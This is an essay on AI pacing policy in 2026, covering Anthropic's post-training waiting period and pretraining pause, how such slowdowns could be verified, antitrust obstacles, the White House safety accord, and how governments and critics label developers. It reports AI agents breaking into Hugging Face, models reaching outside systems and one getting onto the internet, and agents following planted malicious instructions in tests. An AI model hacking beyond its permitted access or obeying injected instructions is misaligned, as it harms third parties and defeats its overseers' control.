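If a model speeds up research by a factor of 1.2, moving from 14 days to 60 would set Anthropic back by less than eight more days per model. Anthropic's decision to stay at 14 suggests that it expects future models to speed up research by more than 1.2 times, or that it is unwilling to accept a small delay on every model when its rivals accept none.

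Lifland has estimated the effects with a detailed model of AI progress. If companies applied a wait of 60 to 90 days to every improvement from January 2027, full automation of AI research would arrive about two months later, and automation of nearly all white-collar work about three and a half to five months later. The 14-day wait would delay them by about two and four weeks respectively, if it stayed in force throughout. These delays are longer than a single wait would cause because the waits add up over many models. All the figures are medians of very wide ranges.

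More surprisingly, he finds that six weeks without pretraining would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks the model understates the delay a little. In the meantime, researchers can still improve their methods and refine the models they have. Amodei is right that six weeks is a long time when companies are months apart, but a company that delays one stage of its work by six weeks may lose far less time overall.

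Anthropic said the delay was instead meant to protect the next model's weights and improve its alignment before training began. Six weeks could help a great deal with that, even if the delay barely changed when anything else happened.

### Checking that a company has slowed down

Outsiders can see when a company releases a model, but they can't see its training runs. After Anthropic announced its delay, a commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether the company might have just finished pretraining one set of models and moved on to the later phases, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that an employee would expose such a deception. A third thought that Anthropic would not sacrifice its reputation for such a small gain unless it was within a few months of building superintelligence.

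That exception matters, because a promise to slow down is meant for exactly that period.

Evaluators inside a company could check fairly easily whether it was pretraining a new model. A large run occupies many thousands of chips for weeks, and records of their activity would be difficult to fake. A waiting period is harder to check, because the safety team may legitimately be using the same model, and much of the work advances both safety and capabilities. A tool that finds errors in training code, for example, makes the next model safer but also speeds up its development. An evaluator would have to judge what each project was for, and the company's staff would know more about that.

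Cheating can also take less obvious forms. Anthropic's 14 days begin after training, and its promise does not mention partly trained versions, which might already be good enough to help with research. An industry-wide rule would have to define when training ends, but developers often keep refining a model after people start using it.

### Deciding which models count

Anthropic's promise applies to models that advance the frontier, and Amodei's proposed law applies to models with "significantly greater capabilities". Both phrases are open to interpretation. A developer could improve its model by 3% ten times, for a total gain of about 34%, without any single step looking significant. Lifland assumes in his estimates that the wait would apply to every such step, and he calls this assumption generous.

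The frontier could also mean either the company's own best model or the best in the industry. In October, Gemini 4 Argon was well behind Claude Opus 5.5 on Artificial Analysis' index, so under an industry-wide definition Google could have used Argon for research immediately while Anthropic waited. Such a rule would help trailing companies catch up, which would give the leader a reason to oppose it. A rule that made each company wait after surpassing its own best model would be more even-handed, but it would also restrain developers whose models posed little new danger.

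A law based on the computing power used in training would be easier to apply, but it would miss a model that became more capable through better methods. Automated AI researchers are supposed to find such methods.

### Competition law

An agreement between rivals to develop products more slowly looks a lot like a cartel. Competition law exists partly to stop companies from agreeing to offer customers less than they would under competition, and a joint pause would be such an agreement, whatever its motive.

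Amodei asked Washington for a narrow antitrust waiver that would let the companies discuss safety without requiring governments to take part. An American waiver would not make those discussions legal in Europe, where the same companies do business. Constantin points out that the European Union stopped granting individual exemptions in 2004. Its only guidance since then that offers some protection for standards agreed between competitors concerns sustainability.

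Antitrust law can discourage cooperation even where it would not forbid it. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argues that uncertainty about the rules, both real and imagined, already makes AI companies wary of working together on safety. The problem is most serious for a coordinated pause. The article quotes a leading developer that expects it would "slow down or temporarily pause" if others near the frontier verifiably did the same. If lawyers will not let companies discuss the terms, several companies could be willing to pause on that condition and still all continue development.

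Companies can do a good deal without an antitrust exemption. Altman said that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or legislation before working on safety, according to ABC News. A company can delay its own training run without making an agreement with anyone. If evaluators publish their findings, rivals can learn how fast a company is moving without meeting privately. A law that imposes the same waiting period on everyone also removes the need for an agreement. Antitrust law is therefore a serious obstacle to a negotiated joint pause, but it gives companies little reason to do nothing.

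### Companies that have not joined

Meta does not appear in Berkowitz's account of the September endorsements. Its newest model is well behind the leaders, so Meta currently does little to limit how far they can slow down. But Google's recovery showed how quickly a rich company can return to the front, and a developer can cause an accident without having the best model. Meta was among the companies that disclosed unauthorized hacking by their own models in the summer.

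SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind are harder to classify, since their leaders agreed with the essay but promised nothing specific. According to Berkowitz, nothing comparable happened among Chinese developers.

Each company that doesn't join the slowdown makes it harder for the others to continue it, so Amodei wants governments to require every frontier company to do what Anthropic has begun doing voluntarily.

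### Whether the steps are too small

Olle Häggström compares the race to driving through thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon. In September he understood Amodei to be proposing to slow from 90 kilometres an hour to 50, when the only safe course was to stop. After the second essay, he revised the lower speed from 50 to 85. Häggström (2026) calculates in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that if six more generations of Claude lead to a system nobody can stop, waiting 14 days for each would add 84 days of life.

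Even that is generous, as Häggström says himself, because it assumes no progress during the waits. By the formula above, the 84 days shrink to 42 if each model doubles the speed of research, and to 14 if each makes it 1.2 times as fast.

Häggström wants Anthropic to stop unilaterally and raise awareness, which supporters call SURA. He rejects the excuse that others would carry on, arguing that a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay doing so. Amodei answers that stopping is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build the technology first and because he believes it can be built safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

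A commenter on StanislavKrym's post used numbers to make a similar defence. If AI has an 80% chance of turning out well when Anthropic builds it first and only 60% when someone else does, then dropping out lowers the odds for everyone. The argument is valid, but staff at another company could make the same calculation with the names reversed. It also leaves out the chance that a company which stopped would persuade others to follow. If a general halt would raise the odds of a good outcome to 95%, stopping is the better choice when it has more than a 57% chance of causing that halt. Few people would put the chance that high, though it might be higher for Anthropic, given its prominence, than for any other company.

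Because the top three companies are nearly level, a halt by Anthropic would hardly delay frontier AI development unless others followed. The case for stopping alone therefore depends almost entirely on its political effect.

Lifland takes a middle position. He thinks the 14-day wait is worth having and good practice for a longer one, because companies and evaluators will discover the difficulties while the stakes are lower. Anthropic says it may lengthen the wait over time, but this is less reassuring because it hasn't said what would make it do so.

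### Whether they are needed at all

Other critics doubt the motive. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of arguing for ending open-source AI and concentrating power in Anthropic, according to Berkowitz. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, the essay was just a bid for regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules that govern them to suit themselves.

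OpenAI's second pause and Anthropic's training delay have since partly met that challenge. Anthropic's proposals also include rules that a company seeking comfortable regulation would normally oppose. Amodei wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and he opposes weakening companies' liability for harm. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes these passages and agrees with them in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. The suspicion still has some basis. Mandatory tests cost a small developer proportionally more than a large one, and because nobody can recall a model once its weights are public, a power to block releases would most burden developers who publish their weights.

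One could also accept that the companies are sincere and still think the danger is exaggerated. Nobody was hurt in the Hugging Face incident, and the economic damage was small. Amodei's reply depends on his forecast that more capable agents could soon do far worse, a personal judgement that events have not yet tested.

People who doubt that AI research will accelerate as Amodei fears have less reason to object to waiting periods than to the other proposals, because the waits would barely slow companies down if the doubters are right. If new models speed up research by only 5%, for example, a 14-day wait sets a company back about 16 hours. The setback becomes large only if each model makes research much faster than the last, in which case the acceleration is real.

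## How governments label developers

David Sacks was expressing an opinion, as a rival or an investor might, when he accused AI companies of seeking regulatory capture. But officials can also act on the labels they give companies. A government's label can lead to a canceled contract or an investigation, determine which law applies, and show investors which companies have allies in government.

Some labels are legal categories. If the US Defense Department classes a supplier as a "supply chain risk", the department's contractors have to respond. Words like "doomer" and "hoax" have no legal force, but when a president uses them, agencies and Congress can infer which proposals are likely to succeed.

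### Sacks's charges against Anthropic

Sacks, a venture capitalist, was the White House AI and crypto czar until March 2026 and still advises Donald Trump on technology. He was criticizing Anthropic well before the calls for a slowdown. In October 2025 he wrote on X that the company was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a rush of state AI laws that he thought were hurting startups. Anthropic had recently endorsed California's law on frontier models, which puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The law is a poor example of regulatory capture because those duties apply to Anthropic but not to startups.

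*David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026) describes a different charge that Sacks made in July 2026. Critics were calling Chinese open models tainted by the theft of intellectual property. Sacks replied that this label would stop American developers from building on the models, and that Anthropic "doesn't want to have the competition". He cited two American companies that had built on the Chinese model Kimi K2.5, the startup Thinking Machines and the coding company Cursor. Anthropic does sell closed models that compete with free ones, so it has the interest he describes, but that doesn't settle whether the Chinese developers copied anything.

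Trump's former AI czar responded to the September essay by saying that Anthropic and OpenAI were the frontier and could simply agree not to build superintelligence. He objected to what they wanted in return, according to Constantin (2026) in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. He told them to stop pretending that the government had to suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel" and asking for an approval process that would override product liability. He also questioned whether METR was independent. In CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, he said of the fears about AI, "I think this is becoming a panic."

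"Cartel" is a harsh word for a real legal problem, and Sacks's reply doesn't address why the companies asked, which is that they fear falling behind if they slow down alone. He relies on liability to make developers careful. That can work for harms a company can pay for, but hardly for a catastrophe that no insurer will cover.

Constantin points out that Europe has already extended liability in this way. From 9 December 2026, EU law treats standalone software as a product under strict liability. An injured person has to show that the software was defective but not that its maker was careless, so courts don't have to decide whether a developer was reckless. The EU has added this liability to its rules on AI models, whereas Sacks wants liability instead of an approval process.

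### The Defense Department and Anthropic

The strongest label any government gave an American developer in 2026 came from a contract dispute. In July 2025 the Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Anthropic did not allow the military to use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that the department's AI contracts permit any lawful use.

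| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 February | Hegseth gives Amodei three days to accept any lawful use |
| 26 February | Amodei refuses |
| 27 February | Trump tells all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, Hegseth announces that he will designate the company a supply chain risk, and OpenAI announces its own agreement for classified work |
| Early March | The department formally notifies Anthropic, which sues in two courts |
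| 26 March | A federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocks Trump's order and the designation |
| 8 April | An appeals court in Washington refuses to suspend a parallel designation under a second law |

Before the deadline, Hegseth had also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government compel companies to supply what it needs. Amodei noted that the two threats contradicted each other, since one treated Anthropic as a security risk and the other treated Claude as essential to national security.

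The designation exists to keep out suppliers that might sabotage military systems. Anthropic said the government had never before publicly applied it to an American company. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, but the formal notice covered only the use of Claude in defence contracts. Anthropic told the court that the government's actions could cost it billions of dollars in revenue that year.

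The government argued that Anthropic might disable or alter its models during a war. Judge Rita Lin was not persuaded and called the measures "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation", meaning that the government was probably punishing the company for criticising it in public. Both courts' rulings were preliminary, and together they left Anthropic excluded from defence contracts but free to work with other agencies while the cases continued.

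Altman said that OpenAI's agreement prohibited domestic mass surveillance and required human responsibility for the use of force, which sounds close to what Anthropic had asked for. But OpenAI accepted the department's wording on lawful use and tied its limits to existing law, whereas Anthropic wanted the contract to rule out both uses even where the law allowed them. A military can understandably object to a supplier that keeps a veto, but the department could have ended the contract and bought from someone else without calling the supplier a security risk.

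### Two weeks in September

On 13 September, reporters at Trump's golf course in Ireland asked him whether the AI industry should slow down or face more regulation. He said that "very negative forces" were raising fears of things that "won't happen", according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. He did not rule out regulation, saying "We could put guardrails", but he was cautious about it mainly because of China, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins".

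The next day Trump pushed back for the third time in three days. Scribner (2026) states his view in the title, *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs*. By 15 September he was calling himself the "Hoax Buster", and *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) describes him as recasting the safety debate in personal terms. Officials in his administration were quietly split over whether to rein in AI, according to Raw Story's *Existential threat divides White House* (2026).

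Trump was wrong to call at least part of what he was dismissing a "hoax," because OpenAI's agents had already broken into Hugging Face. Human extinction is still a forecast, and one can reject it without denying the break-in.

On 24 September, Curi and Caputo (2026) reported in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* that Trump's allies were now trying to make Amodei the face of AI "doomerism". Four days later, Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's man of the moment* that Amodei had gone from the target of a smear campaign to a guest at a private White House dinner with Trump. On 29 September he returned to the White House to sign an agreement. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that he said there, "We can win safely", if the companies worked with the president and did it right.

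### The White House accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", carries seven signatures. Trump signed, along with Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which makes most of the industry's chips. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reproduces much of the text. Each company that trains and deploys frontier models commits to "four layers of controls and audits":

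1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and are meant to ensure that models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
2. An internal team with real authority checks that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
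4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company deals with what they find.

The wording about hacking responds to recent incidents. Three of the signatories had disclosed cases in which their models reached outside systems, including four at Anthropic (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

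Three of the accord's four layers are inside the company. The other is an outside evaluator who could inform the public, but the companies appear free to choose their evaluators and keep the findings private, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers*. The accord sets no penalty for breaking it, and the four layers include no limit on how fast companies develop AI and no level of danger at which they must stop. Trump called the accord "morally binding". The text leaves open the possibility that, over time, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

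Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Trump compared the accord to a constitution and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to Trump, while Amodei called the accord only "a start". On the same day, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Because every leading American developer can sign the accord, whatever its record, a signature does not help anyone tell which developers are careful.

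The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. Sacks had warned of a cartel only two weeks before. He was objecting to rivals agreeing to slow down, which these meetings do not require, so he had not necessarily contradicted himself. Officials had shown that they would welcome cooperation on safety as long as it did not slow development.

An earlier arrangement was even harder for outsiders to judge. In August, the government met with the large developers and set up a voluntary security review for advanced models before release. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that smaller labs were unhappy. A company that has not seen the rules cannot easily contest how officials classify its model.

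### From "artificial" to "super"

On the day of the accord, Trump also issued an executive order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (The White House, 2026), directing federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in official documents that are not statutes. According to TechSpot, Trump had said that "artificial" made the technology sound "fake".

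In the industry, "superintelligence" usually means a hypothetical system that surpasses the best human minds in almost every field. Trump's order applies the term to everything that US law already calls artificial intelligence, which is any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals set by people. The term now officially covers even spam filters. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, adds that Trump's science adviser had 60 days, until 28 November, to draft a legal definition.

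The change matters most to people who want to restrict hypothetical superintelligence, such as Senator Bernie Sanders, who has called on Congress to ban it. Under the order's definition, such a ban would cover nearly all software that learns from data, which makes the proposal sound absurd without addressing its merits.

The word has also become a test of loyalty. Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that Trump has labelled people who still say "artificial intelligence" as "the enemy". Governor Gavin Newsom of California ordered state agencies to keep the old term. Federal agencies have mostly adopted the new one, but not consistently. Six of 12 projects in an Energy Department announcement about "Super Intelligence" have "AI" in their names. On 4 December, Trump said that the technology might sometimes be "too super" and that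 "we have to be a little bit careful with that", which is closer to Amodei's position than anything Trump had said in mid-September.

### The Federal Trade Commission

While Trump praised self-policing, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was investigating two of the companies that had signed the accord, Anthropic and OpenAI. In mid-October the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed both over possible violations of consumer protection law, in an inquiry it had begun that summer, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). It reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026) reports that people at other AI companies had received similar demands.

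A subpoena is a demand for evidence, not a finding of wrongdoing. The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive practices, and a company deceives its customers if it promises more safety than it provides. A developer that publishes safety commitments therefore gives the agency more statements to check than one that promises nothing.

### Chinese models and American chips

American officials have differed in how they describe Chinese models. When DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, Trump called it a wake-up call for American industry and said cheaper methods could be a good thing. In April, a House committee on the Chinese Communist Party called DeepSeek "a profound threat to our nation's security" in *DeepSeek Unmasked* (2025), citing user data flowing to China, censorship, and suspected copying of American models.

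That September, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested DeepSeek's models against American ones. Agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as the American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their tasks. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick drew a much wider conclusion from this measured difference in risk, that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". The test covered only one foreign company's models, so it can't show that relying on a French company's models, for example, is dangerous.

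Sacks's defence of models built on Kimi depends on a distinction that Lutnick did not make. Someone who uses DeepSeek's app sends data to China, but a company that downloads the weights and runs them on its own machines does not. Sacks argued that once an American company has trained the model further, it is "not a Chinese model anymore". He is right about the data, but the vulnerability to planted instructions is in the model itself, so a downloaded copy would still have it unless the new owner trained it out.

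China's government has objected when other countries restrict or warn against Chinese AI technology, but it has also raised security concerns about an American chip. In February 2025, as other countries restricted DeepSeek, its Foreign Ministry objected to stretching the concept of national security and politicising trade and technology. In May, its Commerce Ministry called American warnings against using Huawei's AI chips unilateral bullying and protectionism. That July, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected "backdoors" in a chip made for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied that the chip had any. Both governments have treated the other's technology as a security risk, and customers in other countries have little way to tell which warnings are based on evidence.

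### The same companies seen from Europe

Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train it. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. The same rule applies to OpenAI, DeepSeek and France's Mistral if they offer such a model in the EU. A developer can argue that its model is not dangerous enough for the label, and the Commission can apply the label to models below the threshold.

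A threshold like this is hard to manipulate to favor a particular developer, but it measures the effort that went into a model, not the harm the model could do. European officials also distinguish companies by how far they cooperate. In July 2025, Meta refused to sign the code of practice that accompanies the law, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The Commission had said that signing would give companies a simpler way to show that they comply with the law.

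Britain's AI Security Institute mostly describes models instead of companies. In April 2026 it reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the institute's simulated attack on a corporate network. It added that the network had no active defenders, so the result did not show that the model could break into a well-protected one. Such test results come about as close to measuring risk as any official label does. But the institute can test only the models it receives, and in September Anthropic declined to submit its latest one.

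European officials have also been blunt. In January 2026, users of Musk's Grok were generating sexualised images of real people without their consent. On 12 January, the British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation into X, the social network where Grok operates. The European Commission followed two weeks later, after its spokesman had called the images illegal and disgusting. On the same day that Ofcom acted, Hegseth announced that the US military would bring Grok into its networks. Neither Ofcom nor Hegseth was judging the whole of Grok, since a regulator of online harm and a defence secretary look for different things. Still, their decisions show that one government's opinion of a developer may not be shared by others.

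### Similar acts, different labels

American officials have also disagreed about Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which the company restricted to selected organisations in April. Sacks wrote at the time that the world had to take the model's cyber threat seriously, but added that Anthropic had a history of scare tactics. The table lists this case alongside the labels already described.

| Act | Approving or neutral label | Hostile label |
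|---|---|---|
| Releasing a powerful model | Kimi K2.5: a legitimate base for American products (Sacks) | DeepSeek's models: "a profound threat" (House committee) |
| Withholding one | Mythos Preview: a threat to take seriously (Sacks) | Anthropic: a history of scare tactics (Sacks) |
| Disclosing an incident | The signatories, three of which had recently disclosed incidents: "tremendous self-policing" (Trump) | OpenAI and Anthropic: possible violations of consumer law (FTC) |
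| Asking for regulation | The signatories, who accepted that laws might follow: "accepting responsibility" (Sacks) | Anthropic: "regulatory capture" (Sacks); unnamed advocates: "very negative forces" (Trump) |

Officials have responded to each act with both kinds of label, so the act alone does not determine which one they use. However, the acts being compared are only roughly alike. Trump praised the signatories for their pact, not for admitting to incidents, and accepting that laws might one day make sense is a much weaker position than asking for a law now.

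### What the labels track

Some labels are based on measured risk. The British institute's reports and the Commerce Department's tests of DeepSeek rest on experiments that others could repeat, and the EU's threshold rests at least on a quantity. None of the harshest labels for American developers had a similar basis. In the Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic, the government inferred the danger of sabotage from how the company had negotiated.

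The events of September also count against the idea that Trump's labels tracked risk. Amodei went from the face of "doomerism" to a fellow signatory in five days. Anthropic's models cannot have become much safer in that time, but his relations with the White House had changed. Officials may also have learned more, because OpenAI had halted training on 20 September after another model got onto the internet, but that would be a reason to take the warnings more seriously, not to think better of a particular developer.

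Politics explains a good deal, and Judge Lin's ruling is the strongest evidence for this because she had examined the government's own account of its reasons. It is harder to say which part of Anthropic's politics mattered, because the company was asking for regulation, refusing military uses, publicly criticising the administration and opposing the president's allies on open models at the same time. Altman and Musk agreed with Amodei's September essay within hours, yet the campaign singled out Amodei, possibly because Trump's circle already disliked him or because he had written the essay. No one could tell which unless a company on good terms with the White House were the first to propose the same law.

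A developer's location is sometimes real evidence of danger, because a government can compel companies on its territory to hand over data. A national label becomes a prejudice when it stays on a model after the reason for it has gone, for example when someone runs the weights at home and has fixed the weaknesses that tests found. The Anthropic designation shows that being American gives a developer only limited protection from being labeled a risk.

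Nearly every party has a commercial interest, so having one does little to distinguish them, and an interested party can still be right. Anthropic benefits if customers distrust free Chinese models, American startups benefit if customers trust those models, and Trump thinks the country that leads in AI wins outright. The FTC may eventually provide better evidence than any of these speeches, because it can compel companies to produce their internal records. But its choice of Anthropic and OpenAI as targets is hard to interpret, because they are among the leading developers, the most open about their own incidents, and the ones that had asked the government to slow them down.

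## How critics, staff and the public label developers

People outside government use labels to persuade, since they cannot cancel contracts or issue subpoenas. In autumn 2026, scientists, campaigners and former employees called Anthropic reckless, while some of its customers complained that it was too cautious. These groups disagree partly because critics use "reckless" for at least three different faults.

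### Three meanings of "reckless"

A developer can be reckless because it imposes a large risk on other people, because it knows about the risk and goes ahead anyway, or because it takes the risk when a safer option is available. American criminal law usually requires all three, defining recklessness as the conscious disregard of a substantial and unjustifiable risk. Critics of AI companies often show only one of these and leave readers to assume the rest.

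A developer that warns loudly about the risk of its own work is easier to accuse of knowing recklessness than one that reached the same conclusion and kept quiet. The size of the risk depends on what a company builds and how well it controls it, whatever it tells the public. But if two companies run identical projects, each with a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, and only one publishes that figure, critics can prove from that company's own words that it knew. To prove the same of the silent company, they would need internal documents or a witness.

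Whether a company has a safer option depends partly on its rivals. The argument that someone else would build the technology anyway may therefore justify taking part in a race, but it doesn't justify every decision along the way. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 10% if a company stays in the race and 12% if it drops out and leaves the field to less careful rivals. Dropping out would then raise the risk. But if the company could lower the 10% to 8% by spending two more months on its next model, it couldn't use those rivals as an excuse for working at full speed.

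Anthropic's public statements have given its critics plenty of evidence that it knows the dangers of AI. Axios' *Anthropic's warning to the world* (2026) describes a 38-page essay from January in which Amodei warned that superhuman AI would do civilisation-level damage unless people acted quickly and wisely. *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that in June the company wanted AI developers, including itself, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown in case models began building their own successors. Anthropic also told prospective shareholders that its position on safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action", according to *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026).

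A critic can accuse a company of knowing recklessness without believing in the danger. In *Anthropic just threatened to kill billions of people*, Cal Newport attacks Anthropic employees for claiming to be building a weapon of mass destruction and having no interest in stopping. But he rejects their prediction, and titled another essay *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*. If he is right, Anthropic is not endangering humanity's survival, and his complaint is that its staff would be willing to endanger it. Newport also calls the OpenAI experiments behind the Hugging Face break-in reckless, but in that case he can point to actual harm from a fairly common technology.

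### Warnings from staff

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a pretraining researcher, announced he was leaving Anthropic. He had moved there from OpenAI because of Anthropic's reputation for safety, according to *AI Safety Is Having a Moment* (Thompson, 2026). Coxon wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly" and that both were "gambling with our lives". His post received more than 100 million views in a day, and dozens of politicians around the world called for new safety rules.

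Coxon had worked at both companies, so he was in a good position to judge how fast they were moving and how they treated safety. But his warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade is a forecast about systems that do not exist yet, and experience training today's models is of limited use in making it.

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment science, replied that "Jacob is correct" and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. His concern was superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement (RSI), so the estimate does not conflict with METR's finding that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low. Nobody can test the estimate, and another expert might choose one ten times smaller. But it is strong evidence of what people inside the company believe, because Hubinger works on the problem and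 is still employed there, whereas an employee who leaves might be unusually worried or unhappy for other reasons. Constantin (2026) reports in *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* that other AI researchers backed Coxon's warning and the Pentagon rejected it.

OpenAI's leaders have made similar admissions. Thompson notes that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its chief research officer, Mark Chen, signed July's "Pacing the Frontier" letter, as did Amodei and senior researchers from Google DeepMind and Meta. The letter describes "a real risk" that AI development could accelerate beyond human understanding or control. Anyone who accuses Anthropic of knowing about the danger and continuing can therefore say the same of OpenAI. Thompson himself criticizes leaders across the industry for publishing warnings and then going back to building more powerful AI.

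Some people in AI safety consider Anthropic the most dangerous developer. In Nolan's *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (2026), Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, says many researchers he knows think it is "the most likely company to get everyone killed". This is second-hand, and Adler doesn't say how many researchers he means. The description could also be true of a company more careful than all its rivals, because the developer furthest ahead will probably be the first to build a system nobody can control, if anyone does.

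Anthropic's reply to Coxon's warning was about the industry as a whole. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* quotes a spokesperson who wanted developers to adopt "a lawful, verifiable way to work together" on pacing their releases. The reply answers the charge that a safer course was available by implying that the safest course requires rivals to cooperate, but it does not explain what Anthropic could do alone.

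### The statements of 18 November

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published *The MisAnthropic Statement* the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. Its signatories accuse Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first, of using safety as a brand to attract investors and employees, and of weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for self-serving regulation. They call Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and urge people to reject its "reckless attempt to amass power".

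The Future of Life Institute issued its own release the same day, condemning Anthropic's "reckless race" to recursive self-improvement. The institute's chair, Max Tegmark, and its president, Anthony Aguirre, had signed the joint statement. The release also quotes the statement as a call to "curb Anthropic's political influence", but the published statement does not contain those words.

About 430 people had signed by the evening of 19 November, according to Frank (2026) in *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart*. They included three winners of the Fields Medal in mathematics, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the Nobel laureate in economics Oliver Hart. Constantin (2026) points out in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that the signatories seldom agree about AI. Several run campaigns to pause its development, while Guillaume Verdon founded the "e/acc" movement, which advocates developing it as fast as possible.

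The phrase "reckless attempt to amass power" allows people with different concerns to sign the same statement. Those who fear extinction can object to the race, while those who want faster progress can object to one company gaining too much power, though the two groups would disagree about what Anthropic should do instead. Some signatories also have business interests. Thomas Wolf co-founded Hugging Face, which distributes open models that compete with Claude, and Igor Babuschkin co-founded xAI and now runs another AI company.

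The long list of distinguished signatories shows that dislike of Anthropic is widespread, but it adds little evidence about risk because many of them work in other fields. The specific charges are easier to check.

### Checking the charges

Anthropic's own documents support the charge that it is pursuing what it warns about. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's stock market filing, Mowshowitz (2026) identifies "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement (RSI), as Anthropic's core business plan. Anthropic told investors that it would lose to rivals if it did not achieve this.

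Tegmark goes further and accuses Anthropic of having "two faces", one that warns the public and one that pursues RSI in private. The evidence for secrecy is weaker. The 2023 investor presentation was private until someone leaked it, but anyone can read the stock market filing, and Anthropic published an essay in June about handing more of its AI development to Claude. *Anthropic's IPO statement* (Carpenter, 2026) quotes one of the filing's warnings, that flaws in current models could spread to later ones and compound "in ways that may be difficult to detect or remediate".

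Anthropic emphasized existential risk less to investors than to the public. Mowshowitz finds that its filing mentions this risk only briefly and treats most alignment problems as ordinary ones. He thinks the filing plays down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to pay for safety.

The Future of Life Institute writes that Anthropic "has spent years telling the world to slow down". The 2023 document the institute cites warned that using AI in AI research could bring catastrophic risks sooner. This was a warning about speed, but Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense that year. Anthropic's clearest calls for a slowdown date from 2026. In June of that year, it suggested that a slowdown might help if developers elsewhere agreed and someone could enforce it, as Bloomberg reported in *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026). The institute therefore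 exaggerates how long Anthropic has been contradicting itself, although the company did contradict itself in 2026.

*The MisAnthropic Statement* accuses Anthropic of weakening its safety pledges. In February, Anthropic did drop its promise to pause, but the statement is wrong to say it did so "quietly", because the company published the new policy and its executives defended it to reporters. The word better fits Anthropic's disclosure in November, in an amendment to its stock market filing, that it had met its threshold for automated research. The institute adds that Anthropic removed "key tripwires" for recursive self-improvement. The automated research threshold still exists, but reaching it no longer obliges the company to stop.

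Anthropic's record on lobbying for weaker rules is mixed. According to the institute, the company refused to support a California safety bill in 2024 until legislators had removed important provisions. Amodei says the company argued for a stronger version of the law that California passed the following year.

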